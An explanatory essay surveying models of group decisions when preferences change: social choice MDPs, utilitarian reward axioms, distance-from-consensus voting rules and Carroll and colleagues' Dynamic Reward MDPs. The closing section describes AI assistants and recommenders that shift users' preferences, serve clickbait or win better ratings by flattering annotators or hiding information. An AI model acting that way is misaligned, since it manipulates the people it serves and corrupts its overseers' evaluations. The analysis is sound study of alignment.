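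Randomising works well with the stubborn voter. Tossing a fair coin whenever the two voters disagree gives each an equal chance of winning, and this policy is worth about 18.2 starting from xy. Choosing x once and y ever after is worth 18.1 and lets each voter win one of the two disagreements. Parkes and Procaccia's framework excludes both procedures, because the first is random and the second depends on memory. Under either procedure, both voters still end up preferring y, because only voter 1 can be persuaded.

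## Judging long-run outcomes by utilities that change

In Parkes and Procaccia's model, the reward can measure whatever the designer cares about, including how often the designer's own favourite wins. Kulkarni and Neth put their axioms on the reward function instead of the policy, and they want the reward to measure how well the decisions suit the voters. They replace each voter's ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every alternative. The best policy can then choose an alternative that every voter opposes, and Kulkarni and Neth think this is sometimes right.

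Suppose a film club screens either a thriller (x) or a silent film (y) each week. The members are now in profile A, where each gets a utility of 2 from a thriller and 1 from a silent film. Thrillers don't change their tastes, but a single silent film would permanently convert everyone and move the club to profile B.

| Profile | Utility of x | Utility of y | Profile after x | Profile after y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
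| A | 2 | 1 | A | B |
| B | 0 | 5 | B | B |

Suppose the reward is the members' average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility while the membership is fixed, and the discount factor is 0.9. Showing thrillers forever is worth 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Showing silent films forever is worth 1 for the first week and 0.9 × 50 = 45 for the rest, a total of 46. The optimal policy therefore shows a silent film in profile A, although every member would rather watch a thriller. The two plans are equally good at a discount factor of 0.25, and silent films are better at any higher one, so even a rather impatient club should switch to them.

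The members all have the same utilities, so they have no conflict with one another. A planner who cared only about the worst-off member would get the same figures. The difficulty lies in comparing the members now with the same members later.

### From axioms to a utilitarian reward

A reward function ranks the alternatives within each profile by how much they earn. Kulkarni and Neth impose four axioms on these rankings, three of which restate Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and anonymity in terms of utilities. Pareto requires x to earn more than y if every voter gets more utility from x. Independence lets the ranking of x and y depend on how much utility each voter gets from those two, as well as on which one gives the voter more.

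The remaining axiom, CUC-invariance (for "cardinal unit comparability"), requires the ranking to stay the same if one adds a different constant to each voter's utilities, or multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number. The ranking can therefore depend on how voters' gains and losses compare, but not on how well off one voter is compared with another. This excludes the rule that favours the outcome with the highest utility for the worst-off voter. Suppose x gives two voters utilities of 4 and 1, while y gives them 2 each. The rule picks y. If one subtracts 3 from both of voter 1's utilities, x gives 1 and 1, y gives −1 and 2, and the rule picks x. Total utility is higher under x in both cases.

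Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published the classical theorem behind this approach in 1977. As Kulkarni and Neth state it, a procedure that gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible profile satisfies the four axioms if and only if it ranks alternatives by total utility.

An example with two voters shows roughly why. Suppose a gives them utilities of 0 and 1, b gives 2 and 0, and c gives 1 and 2. In a move from a to b, voter 1 gains two units and voter 2 loses one. In a move from b to c, voter 2 gains two and voter 1 loses one. If the larger gain did not outweigh the smaller loss in one case, it could not do so in the other, because the procedure treats the voters alike and depends only on gains and losses. The procedure would then rank a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, and therefore a at least as high as c. But both voters prefer c to a, so this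 ranking violates Pareto.

This argument needs three alternatives, a condition Kulkarni and Neth don't state. With only two, majority rule also satisfies every axiom, and it can disagree with total utility. Adding a third rules it out because majority rule can then produce cycles. Their version of Pareto also doesn't settle ties, so a procedure could rank by total utility and break ties alphabetically. Both gaps need only small repairs. The film club could meet the three-alternative condition by adding westerns to its list, if everyone values them at −1 in both profiles and they change nobody's taste. None of the figures would change.

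Kulkarni and Neth apply the theorem to reward functions. Rewards are numbers, so they automatically give a complete and transitive ranking in each profile. The classical theorem also needs a ranking for every possible profile, so Kulkarni and Neth define rewards even for profiles that the group can never reach. They conclude that a reward function satisfies the four axioms if and only if it ranks the alternatives in each profile by total utility. They treat this as equivalent to the reward function being "quasi-utilitarian", which means that it has the form

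R(U, a) = f( U₁(a) + U₂(a) + … + Uₙ(a) )

where U is the profile, Uᵢ(a) is voter i's utility for alternative a, and f is a strictly increasing function. If f(u) = u, the reward is simply total utility.

Their main theorem combines this with the standard result that, in an MDP, a policy's value satisfies the Bellman equation exactly when it is the expected discounted sum of rewards. The theorem is that if the four axioms and the Bellman equation hold, a policy is optimal if and only if it maximises the expected discounted sum of f(total utility), where each round's total uses voters' utilities in that round. Kulkarni and Neth propose this as a reasonable standard for groups whose preferences change, but leave open how to choose the discount factor.

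### When every member objects

Kulkarni and Neth keep Pareto as a condition on rewards. In profile A, everyone prefers the thriller, and it earns more, by 2 to 1, as the condition requires. They reject Pareto as a condition on policies, where it would forbid the club from showing a silent film in profile A. They point out that an alternative everyone likes less today may, with high probability, lead to much better results later.

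In cases like MoveOn's, Parkes and Procaccia would require the policy to satisfy Pareto even if this reduced the reward. In the film club, this would mean choosing thrillers forever, and each member would lose 26 units of discounted utility.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the reward represents. In Parkes and Procaccia's model, the designer may be a company promoting a product, so an axiom that stops it from overriding all its users has an obvious purpose. In Kulkarni and Neth's model, the reward reflects the voters' own utility, so a planner who overrides them does so for their benefit. Kulkarni and Neth also limit their claim to long-run welfare and allow that Pareto may be compelling for sequential voting.

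But a film club can be both of these things. Its members may want a good programme and also expect to decide for themselves what to watch. The committee can't justify overruling a unanimous vote merely by predicting that the members will be glad afterwards. They would be glad in profile B, but if they had stayed in profile A they would have been just as glad to have avoided silent films. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the same difficulty with "nudges", which governments use to steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether people are better off by their own standards because of it. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later objected that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

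Much also depends on whether the members are voting on a single film or a whole programme. If they vote on tonight's film, they all choose the thriller. If they vote on a programme to follow from now on, and count their future enjoyment at the level it will actually reach, they all prefer silent films, which are worth 46 to them, against 20 for thrillers. A Pareto condition on whole programmes would then support the policy that the weekly condition forbids. But if they judge the future by their present tastes, silent films forever are worth only 10 to them, against 20 for thrillers, and they would all reject the programme as well as the first film. (For a single person's choices, Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, would disregard the 10, because he thinks it irrelevant how people would have felt about a life if they had never led it.) Kulkarni and Neth's voters have utilities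 only for single alternatives, not for programmes, so the model doesn't determine which of these votes would occur.

Some utilitarians regard the power to change tastes as an advantage. *A Defense of a Preference Based, Long Run Utilitarianism* argues that this power protects minorities. An intolerant majority might enjoy persecuting heretics, but teaching people tolerance would produce more happiness in the long run. However, if the heretics would convert more readily than the majority would become tolerant, the same calculation could favour converting the heretics. The stubborn voter in the earlier example prevailed for a similar reason, since only the other voter's preference could change.

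### A gap in the proof

Kulkarni and Neth's appendix proves less than their theorem states. The proof shows that a reward function satisfying the four axioms ranks the alternatives by total utility within each profile. It doesn't show how rewards in one profile compare with rewards in another. Each profile could therefore have its own increasing function of total utility, but the quasi-utilitarian formula uses a single f for all profiles, and the proof of the main theorem relies on this.

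In the film club example, if every reward in profile B is multiplied by 0.4, a silent film earns 2 there and a thriller still earns 0. All four axioms still hold, because they constrain only the ranking within each profile, which hasn't changed. But silent films forever are now worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the best policy is to stay with thrillers. The choice reverses whenever the multiplier is below 19/45, or about 0.42. No single strictly increasing f could produce these rewards, because average utilities of 2 and 5 now earn the same amount.

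The main theorem's conclusion still holds in this example, because it concerns only policies and another f recommends the same policy. If average utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 5 earn rewards of −1, 0, 10 and 11, then thrillers forever are worth 100 and silent films 99. But a small change to the example gives a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose that a thriller would also convert everyone for good, to a profile C in which thrillers are worth 5 and silent films 0. Both choices now lead to a utility of 5 every week from the second week on, and the thriller is better in the first week, so every increasing f recommends the thriller. Doubling all the rewards in profile B preserves the axioms but makes the silent film better, by 91 to 47. The optimal policy then satisfies all the theorem's assumptions and is not quasi-utilitarian for any f.

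An additional axiom would close this gap by requiring the reward for an alternative to depend only on the list of utilities that the voters get from it. Any two lists can occur in a single profile, where the one with the higher total must have the higher reward, so a single f would cover every profile. The multiplier of 0.4 would violate this axiom, because a utility of 5 for every voter would have to have a higher reward than a utility of 2 for every voter.

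The new axiom makes the substantial assumption that a utility of 5 means the same in profile B as in profile A. It also does not determine the shape of f. The rewards of −1, 0, 10 and 11 satisfy the axiom and favour thrillers, but ordinary addition also satisfies it and favours silent films. The shape of f does not matter in a single vote, since any increasing f picks the same winner, but over many rounds it determines how many good weeks make up for a bad one.

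CUC-invariance causes another problem. It implies that subtracting 3 from everyone's utilities in profile B, which makes silent films worth 2 and thrillers −3, leaves the ranking there unchanged. This is harmless in a single vote, but if one adds up utilities over time, it lowers the value of the plan "silent films forever" from 46 to 19, and thrillers win. Subtracting 3 in both profiles would be harmless, because it lowers the value of each plan by 30. The zero point in profile B matters because the club's decision determines whether profile B ever comes about. Adding up utilities across time therefore depends on a zero point that is arbitrary under CUC-invariance, the axiom that supports adding them up across voters.

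### Putting earlier and later utilities on one scale

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) addresses the same problem in decisions by one person. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She now values the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would then value the police job at 10. Pettigrew recommends using a weighted average of the utilities of her present and future selves. If her present self has weight α and her future self 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

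The calculation makes sense only if the 3, the 5 and the 10 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, since averaging Celsius readings from the north with Fahrenheit readings from the south would not give the Earth's average temperature. A scale needs both a unit and a zero. In many decisions, people's scales need only share a unit, because moving one person's zero changes the value of every option equally. Pettigrew shows that a common unit is not enough when the options lead to different future selves. He adds that it is also not enough for groups if the decision may affect people's values or which people exist. The film club is such a case, as subtracting 3 in profile B shows.

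A simple way to set a common scale is to give everyone's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive from axioms two rules that add up utilities scaled this way. One rule takes the best and worst from the menu of available alternatives, and the other takes them from everything possible in the setting. They start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a society evaluates gambles by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences, its welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The scaling determines the weights, which the theorem leaves open. Peitler and Schlag also apply their approach to one person's earlier and later selves, who disagree about when to consume.

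Their own application scales each self's utility for whole consumption plans. Adapted to the film club's weekly utilities, the menu rule makes thrillers worth 1 and silent films 0 in profile A, and the reverse in profile B. Thrillers forever are then worth 10 and silent films forever 9, so the club should not switch. The same is true at any discount factor, because the members can already have their favourite every week, and a favourite is never worth more than 1. This scaling treats tastes for thrillers and for silent films as equally good to have, provided the club satisfies them.

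The other rule can give a different answer. Suppose the members can imagine much better evenings than either film. In profile A, a thriller is a fifth of the way from the worst evening to the best, and a silent film is a tenth. In profile B, a silent film is halfway and a thriller is at the bottom. Showing thrillers forever is now worth 2 and showing silent films forever is worth 4.6, so the club should switch. The answer now depends on evenings that will never take place. Peitler and Schlag argue that such alternatives can be relevant, since they put the size of a gain or loss in perspective. Pettigrew thinks they can distort the scale. In his example, a man called Michael keeps imagining worse and worse disasters. Each new disaster becomes the zero point of his scale and raises the utility of everything else, including a lemon ice cream that he likes no more than before.

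Pettigrew considers other methods. Harsanyi suggested imagining being different people in different situations and asking which of these one would prefer. Aneri could do the same with her present and future selves. Paul has argued that people can't do this when an experience would transform them, as parenthood might, though a new taste in films is presumably easier to imagine. Another method is to find things that a person values equally before and after the change, and use them as fixed points. Aneri might say that becoming a police officer has not changed how much she values chocolate ice cream. Pettigrew replies that every complete outcome includes her job, so her value for all of them has changed. The difference in value she sees between an outcome with chocolate ice cream and the same outcome with vanilla may have stayed the same, but that would fix only the unit of her utility scale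 and not its zero.

Pettigrew's own solution is to match intervals. A person compares how much their value for one thing has changed over time with the difference between two things at a single time. A converted member of the film club might judge that silent films have risen by four times thrillers' old lead over them, and that thrillers have fallen by twice that lead. The old lead was 1, so silent films have gone from 1 to 5 and thrillers from 2 to 0. Strictly, Pettigrew matches equal differences, so the member would need pairs of outcomes that used to be 4 and 2 units apart. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero.

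With this method, a planner for a group has to compare different people only once. If the members' utilities share a unit in profile A, and each member can connect their own later utilities to their earlier ones, then everyone's utilities share that unit in profile B too. The members' zeros needn't match, because shifting one member's zero in both profiles adds the same amount to both plans. This works only while the membership stays the same, since a newcomer in profile B has no earlier utilities to compare with.

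Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgments. But the film club's committee has to decide in profile A, when no member has experienced profile B and one trial screening would convert everybody. It would have to rely on predictions, perhaps from people who had come to like silent films elsewhere. These predictions would not need to be very accurate. At a discount factor of 0.9, silent films need to be worth only about 2.1 in profile B for the switch to be worthwhile, so the committee would still be right to switch if it had predicted 5 and the true figure were 3. The greater danger is a bias that all converts share. If conversion leads people to exaggerate how much they now enjoy silent films, or how little they used to, asking more converts will not correct the estimate.

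## Familiar voting rules as ways of moving voters toward consensus

The planners in the last three sections work out a policy from a reward and a forecast of how voters will change. Boutilier and Procaccia instead start with a familiar voting rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, and construct a social choice MDP in which that rule is the best long-run policy. Their construction uses an older account of voting, in which a rule selects the alternative closest to being everyone's first choice.

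### Closeness to unanimity

The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll. Some profiles have an undisputed winner, for instance because every voter ranks the same alternative first. For any other profile, we can find the smallest change to the ballots that would produce such agreement, and choose the alternative that would then win. *Distance from Consensus* (Meskanen and Nurmi, 2006) analyses a range of voting methods as minimising the distance between the actual ballots and a consensus. Such rules are called "distance rationalizable". Consensus can take several forms, but here it means that all voters share a first choice.

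Take five voters and three alternatives:

- Voters 1, 2 and 3: x, y, z
- Voters 4 and 5: y, z, x

The simplest measure of distance counts the voters who would have to change their ballots. Two would have to change to make x everyone's first choice, three for y and all five for z, so x is closest. The closest alternative on this measure is always the one with the most first places, which is the plurality winner.

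Another measure counts the swaps between neighbouring alternatives needed to bring an alternative to the top of every ballot. Bringing x to the top takes four swaps, two each for voters 4 and 5. Bringing y to the top takes three, one each for voters 1, 2 and 3, and z would need eight. Now y is closest. It also wins the Borda count, because an alternative loses one Borda point for every place it stands below the top and needs one swap to climb each place.

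Allowing any distance makes the account too broad to distinguish between voting rules. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, credit two papers from the 1980s with showing that essentially every voting rule minimises some distance to some consensus, though often a very contrived one. They therefore concentrate on distances that compare the two profiles voter by voter and then combine the results, such as by adding them up. Instant-runoff voting, for example, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, does not minimise any reasonable distance of this kind that treats the alternatives alike.

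Suppose that the distance adds up over voters, treats the alternatives alike and never counts a voter as closer to an alternative because the voter ranks it lower. Elkind and colleagues show that the rules that pick the alternative closest to unanimity are then exactly the scoring rules, such as plurality and Borda, which award points for each place on a ballot. No scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent, and in the example Borda does not choose x, even though three of the five voters rank it first.

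None of this explains why a group should want the closest alternative. Writers often describe distance as the number of preference changes needed for agreement, but voters in an ordinary election don't make those changes. Boutilier and Procaccia describe a group whose members do change their preferences to reach agreement.

### From distance to persuasion

In this model, the reward in each round is the number of voters who rank the winner first, as in the earlier example of the stubborn voter. Voters who already rank the winner first keep their rankings. Each other voter moves with probability p to the nearest ranking that has the winner on top, and otherwise keeps their current ranking. The probability p depends on d, the distance between the voter's current ranking and that nearest ranking.

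Boutilier and Procaccia choose p so that the reward the group can expect to lose while waiting for this voter is exactly d. Suppose the same alternative wins every round, and let L be the expected discounted loss from a voter who does not yet support it. The voter costs the group 1 in this round. With probability 1 − p the voter will be in the same position in the next round, when the remaining loss will again be L, discounted once:

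L = 1 + γ(1 − p)L

Setting L equal to d and solving for p gives

p = (1/γ) × (1/d − (1 − γ))

At a discount factor γ of 0.9, a voter at distance 1 converts with probability 1, a voter at distance 2 with probability of about 0.44, and a voter at distance 3 with probability of about 0.26. The probability falls to 0 at distance 10. A voter who never converts produces a total loss of 10, which is the largest loss any probability can produce. To rule out distances this large, the theorem requires γ to be greater than 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest distance between any two rankings.

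Boutilier and Procaccia construct an MDP from a distance. They prove that if the distance adds up over voters and the discount factor is that high, a voting rule is an optimal policy of the MDP if and only if it always picks an alternative closest to unanimity.

For plurality, every voter who does not rank the winner first is at distance 1, so they all adopt the winner at once. For Borda with three alternatives, voters who rank the winner second adopt it at once, and voters who rank it last do so with probability 0.44 in each round. If all five voters in the example supported the winner from the start, the group would earn 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. The value of choosing one alternative forever is 50 minus its distance from unanimity:

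| Alternative chosen | Distance (plurality) | Value | Distance (Borda) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 48 | 4 | 46 |
| y | 3 | 47 | 3 | 47 |
| z | 5 | 45 | 8 | 42 |

A policy cannot do better by first choosing one alternative to prepare voters for another. The proof uses the triangle inequality, the condition that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A voter who ranks x, y, z is two swaps away from ranking z first. If y wins and the voter moves to y, x, z, then z is still two swaps from the top, so the route through y takes three swaps instead of two. Each time a voter converts to the chosen alternative, its lead over each rival also stays the same or grows. The group therefore never has a reason to switch, and could just as well vote once and keep the winner.

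Under Borda's dynamics, y is the better choice because the three supporters of x would switch to y immediately, while voters 4 and 5 would continue to oppose x for a while.

Parkes and Procaccia informally interpret the result to mean that alternatives close to consensus can become winners faster. This fits Borda in the example, since y gains everyone's support after one round and x usually takes longer. It doesn't fit plurality, because under the plurality dynamics every alternative has unanimous support from the second round on, and the winner is only the one that disappoints the fewest people in the first round.

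### Fitting the voters to the rule

The formula for p contains γ, so how easily voters change their minds depends on how much the planner cares about later rounds. It is hard to see why this would be true of real voters. If the probabilities stay at 1 and 0.44 while the discount factor falls to 0.5, the planner loses only about 1.4 in reward while converting a voter who ranks the winner last. Choosing x is then better, because it loses 2.8 in reward while choosing y loses 3. The two losses are equal at a discount factor of 0.6. Borda assigns exactly the right weights to these voters only at 0.9, the discount factor used to set their probabilities.

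The same rule can also be optimal for very different voters. Boutilier and Procaccia themselves analyze Borda with another measure, the total number of places the alternatives move. This doubles the distances, so the probabilities at γ = 0.9 are 0.44 for voters who rank the winner second and 0.17 for those who rank it last. Borda is optimal for this group too. Plurality is optimal whenever all non-supporters convert with the same probability, even if that probability is zero. Knowing that a rule is optimal is therefore not enough to infer how voters respond to its decisions.

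Borda can also be explained without any change in preferences. Suppose one alternative is objectively best and voters make mistakes in identifying it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents a theorem by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that if voters independently place the best of three alternatives first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be the best one. The ratio was chosen to produce Borda, much as Boutilier and Procaccia choose p. A group that accepted this explanation would use Borda to find out which alternative is best, rather than to persuade people, as under the earlier explanation.

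Boutilier and Procaccia call their approach "descriptive" because they use the MDP to interpret a voting rule, not to find one. They acknowledge the objection that their theorem holds only for the particular dynamics they construct, and offer the theorem as a "proof of concept". They add that the designer of a system of software agents could program the agents to revise their preferences in this way.

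The theorem is useful as an interpretation because it measures distance from unanimity in lost reward. If one alternative is half as far from unanimity as another, the group loses half as much reward to disagreement on the way there. This does not give an actual group a reason to adopt Borda. For that, the group would need evidence about how readily its members come to support a winner, and with such evidence it could calculate the right number of points for each place instead of assuming Borda's.

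The reward poses a separate problem because it measures only agreement. Boutilier and Procaccia defend valuing agreement by citing criminal juries, which in many jurisdictions must reach a unanimous verdict. But their reward is the same whether the evidence convinced the last juror or the others wore that juror down, and it does not depend on what the group agrees on. Under Borda's dynamics, choosing z forever is worth 42 out of a possible 50, although nobody ranked z first initially, and the best choice is worth only 47. Any of the three alternatives, if chosen forever, ends up with everyone's support, and the voting rule affects only how much disagreement comes before that. These numbers would not reflect an objection that z is a bad alternative or that people should not have to be talked into it.

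### Voters who resist the winner

In these MDPs a winner can gain supporters but never lose them. The proof depends on this because the value it assigns to a unanimous group assumes that the group will stay unanimous. If voters can turn against a winner, closeness to consensus and long-run value may no longer be equivalent, and how they differ depends on which voters turn.

Suppose first that supporters of the winner stay loyal, but everyone else resents the result and moves the winner to the bottom of their ranking. Nobody's first choice ever changes, so the best policy is to pick the alternative with the most first places every time. In the five-voter example this is x, which earns 3 in every round and 30 in total. Plurality is still optimal, but no longer because it leads voters to agree. Borda picks y in the first round and earns 2. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then move y to the bottom, which makes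 x the Borda winner from the second round on, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. Borda does slightly worse here because picking y first is worthwhile only if the majority comes to support y.

Plurality also fails if a winner can lose its own supporters. Suppose there are only two alternatives, x and y, and x disappoints the voters who wanted it. Whenever x wins, everyone who preferred it switches to y for good, while a win for y changes nobody's mind. If two voters prefer x and three prefer y, choosing y forever is worth 30. Choosing x once and y ever after is worth 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, because the two voters who preferred x switch to y and every later choice satisfies all five. The same is true if only one voter prefers x, so the optimal policy is to pick x unless everyone prefers y.

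This policy is nevertheless distance rationalizable in a slightly wider sense. Boutilier and Procaccia note that their proof still works if the distance from one ranking to another is longer than the distance back. If the distance from preferring y to preferring x is 1 and the distance back is 5, then with five voters x is closest to unanimity unless everyone prefers y. At a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem supplies a group for which the policy is optimal. In that group, supporters of y adopt x as soon as it wins, and supporters of x give in to y with a probability of only 0.11 per round. The same policy therefore suits both voters who move to x when it wins and the earlier voters, who abandon it.

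## Whose evaluation counts: earlier, present or later preferences

Most of the reward functions so far judge each decision by the preferences people hold in that round. In the film club, the best programme changed when members judged the future by their present tastes instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice for one person with an AI assistant. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could obey the earlier Alice or the present one. It could also soothe her worries about her health, so that a later Alice would be content with what she eats. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the same problem for AI companions,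 which can cater to what users want now or challenge it for their long-term benefit.

### One action, several evaluations

Carroll and colleagues' model, the Dynamic Reward MDP, adds a set of "cognitive states" to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the assistant's actions, including beliefs and moods. The assistant's action influences the outside world and the person's next cognitive state. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which also evaluates what the assistant does while the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice can therefore have a view today about how the assistant should treat her after she has changed her mind. A social choice MDP can't represent such views, because its rewards in one profile don't depend on what people in another profile would think.

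In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next round on, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally wants the assistant never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he wants the assistant always to show it, even if he stops being one. His situation is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal according to every cognitive state he could reach.

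Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only the rewards and probabilities must treat them alike. One could reply that a complete description would give Bob and Diana different numbers, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant from people and put it into the rewards.

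### Influence relative to inaction

We can say that an assistant influenced Bob only if we know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, under which the assistant does nothing in every round. A policy influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states differ from those under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal for it influences the person.

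This definition applies whether or not the influence is good, so it covers both Diana's trainer and Bob's assistant. It also doesn't require intent. If developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change its users, the objective would still create an incentive for influence.

The choice of inaction policy matters a great deal. For social media, researchers have compared recommendation systems with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all. The street example also lacks an obvious inaction policy, because the council must leave the street either open or closed. Closing the street is the intervention if it has always been open, but reopening it might be the intervention if an earlier council closed it years ago.

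### Eight objectives

A designer can resolve the ambiguity by deciding whose evaluation counts in each round. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, adding up rewards over a fixed number of rounds without discounting. Two more of their examples show how these objectives differ. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he will pursue it only if his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and gives it −10 a round. In the other, a reader at first gets more reward from clickbait than from ordinary news, but clickbait makes the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Recommending news counts as inaction in this example.

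The table shows what an optimal assistant does over several rounds if Bob starts in his original state.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at the time | Conspiracy theories | Nothing | News, then clickbait in the last round |
| Final | The person's at the end | Conspiracy theories | Poetry until the last round | News |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Nothing | Poetry | Clickbait |
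| Natural shifts | What the person's would have been at the time under inaction | Nothing | Poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at the time, with influence forbidden | Nothing | Nothing | News |
| Myopic | The person's at the time, for one round only | Nothing | Poetry | Clickbait until disillusioned |
| Privileged | One that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
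| ParetoUD | All that the person could reach | Nothing | Nothing | News |

The real-time objective is close to Kulkarni and Neth's standard. If the assistant shows Bob conspiracy theories in every round, it earns −100 in the first and 100 in each later one. Doing nothing earns 10 a round. Doing nothing has the higher total over two rounds (20 against 0), but influencing Bob does over three or more (100 against 30 for three). Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks have a similar objective, because users click according to what they want at the time.

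If the original Bob rated his conversion far below −100 to account for the many later rounds it would spoil, the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The real-time objective can favour influencing a person even when their initial and later evaluations both favour inaction. Suppose someone initially rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but under influence rates them 25 and 20. Over ten rounds, inaction totals 50, while influencing the person in every round except the last totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. As in the film club, the sum depends on a common zero point, and subtracting 20 from both later ratings would make inaction optimal. If the ratings do share a zero point, the total of 185 may represent a real gain in well-being. Carroll and colleagues would still choose inaction out of respect for the person's autonomy.

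Final reward assumes that people judge best in retrospect, but it lets the assistant shape the preferences used to judge it. Even with a single round, converting Bob is optimal, because once converted he rates his conversion at 100. With Derek, the assistant encourages poetry until the last round and then stops, so that he has regained his ambition when he evaluates his years as a poet. The usual form of RLHF resembles this objective because annotators judge a response after reading it, so a response can earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

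Maximizing initial reward protects Bob from conversion, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, and would convert him back if he lost interest for some other reason. With Derek, acting on his initial preferences makes him lose them. The assistant keeps encouraging poetry because Derek wanted it when he was ambitious, even though he is now unhappy. The plan would be the same if his rating were −1,000 instead of −10, because the calculation doesn't include it.

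The natural-shifts objective allows for ordinary changes of mind by using the evaluation the person would have had without the assistant. Without the assistant, Derek would have stayed ambitious and the reader would never have become disillusioned, so the objective ignores their later unhappiness even though the assistant causes it. Constrained real-time reward avoids this problem by allowing only policies under which people change exactly as they would have anyway. This constraint also rules out a therapy chatbot or a tutor whose purpose is to change how people think.

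The privileged objective works well if the designer chooses a suitable evaluation, but it doesn't help them choose one. Even a suitable evaluation can lead the assistant to shift the person's preferences away from it, as happens with Derek's ambition.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, uses the evaluations of all the cognitive states that the person could reach instead of selecting one. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every one of these evaluations. Among such policies, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better under one evaluation and at least as good under the rest. The evaluations don't need a common scale, because ParetoUD compares totals only within each one.

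For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor either way. Taylor would later prefer whichever career was chosen. But every possible Taylor thinks remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career, while constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor undecided.

For Bob, only inaction passes, because the original Bob loses from any other policy. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself. Kanwal and Tran say it passes because it leaves the person's evaluations unchanged, but inaction can change them, as it does when Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD as likely to recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes,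 developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

### Long and short planning horizons

In Bob's case, two rounds are too few for influence to be worthwhile under the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states who can never return to the first after leaving it. They assume that actions have deterministic effects and that there are finitely many states and actions. Suppose the assistant could achieve a higher average reward per round after influencing the person, judged by the second state's evaluation, than the best it could achieve without influence, judged by the first's. Then every optimal policy under the real-time objective influences the person if the planning horizon is long enough.

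The proof works because influence causes a limited loss at the beginning, while its advantage grows with every further round. Bob can return to his original state, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. Even if the loss from his first exposure were 1,000,000 instead of 100, converting him would yield more total reward than inaction after about 11,000 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the later rounds after conversion are worth 900 and inaction is worth 100 in total, so an initial loss above 800 would deter the assistant.

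A short horizon prevents influence that takes many rounds to carry out or to produce a reward. But it also leaves out delayed harms, which is why a myopic assistant serves clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might let a system learn to addict its users. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd number of rounds and suboptimal for every even number.

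It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses each video to maximise the predicted length of the user's whole session. It optimises one choice at a time, but the prediction covers the later choices too. Under idealised conditions, repeated retraining would lead it to the same policy as a system that planned the whole session.

### From one person to a population

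Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover a society by letting each θ stand for the collective's aggregated preferences. If preferences were aggregated by majority rule, ParetoUD would protect every majority that could arise, but not the people those majorities outvoted. To protect them as well, a designer could keep each person's cognitive states separate and require a policy to pass the test for every one of those states, though fewer policies might then pass.

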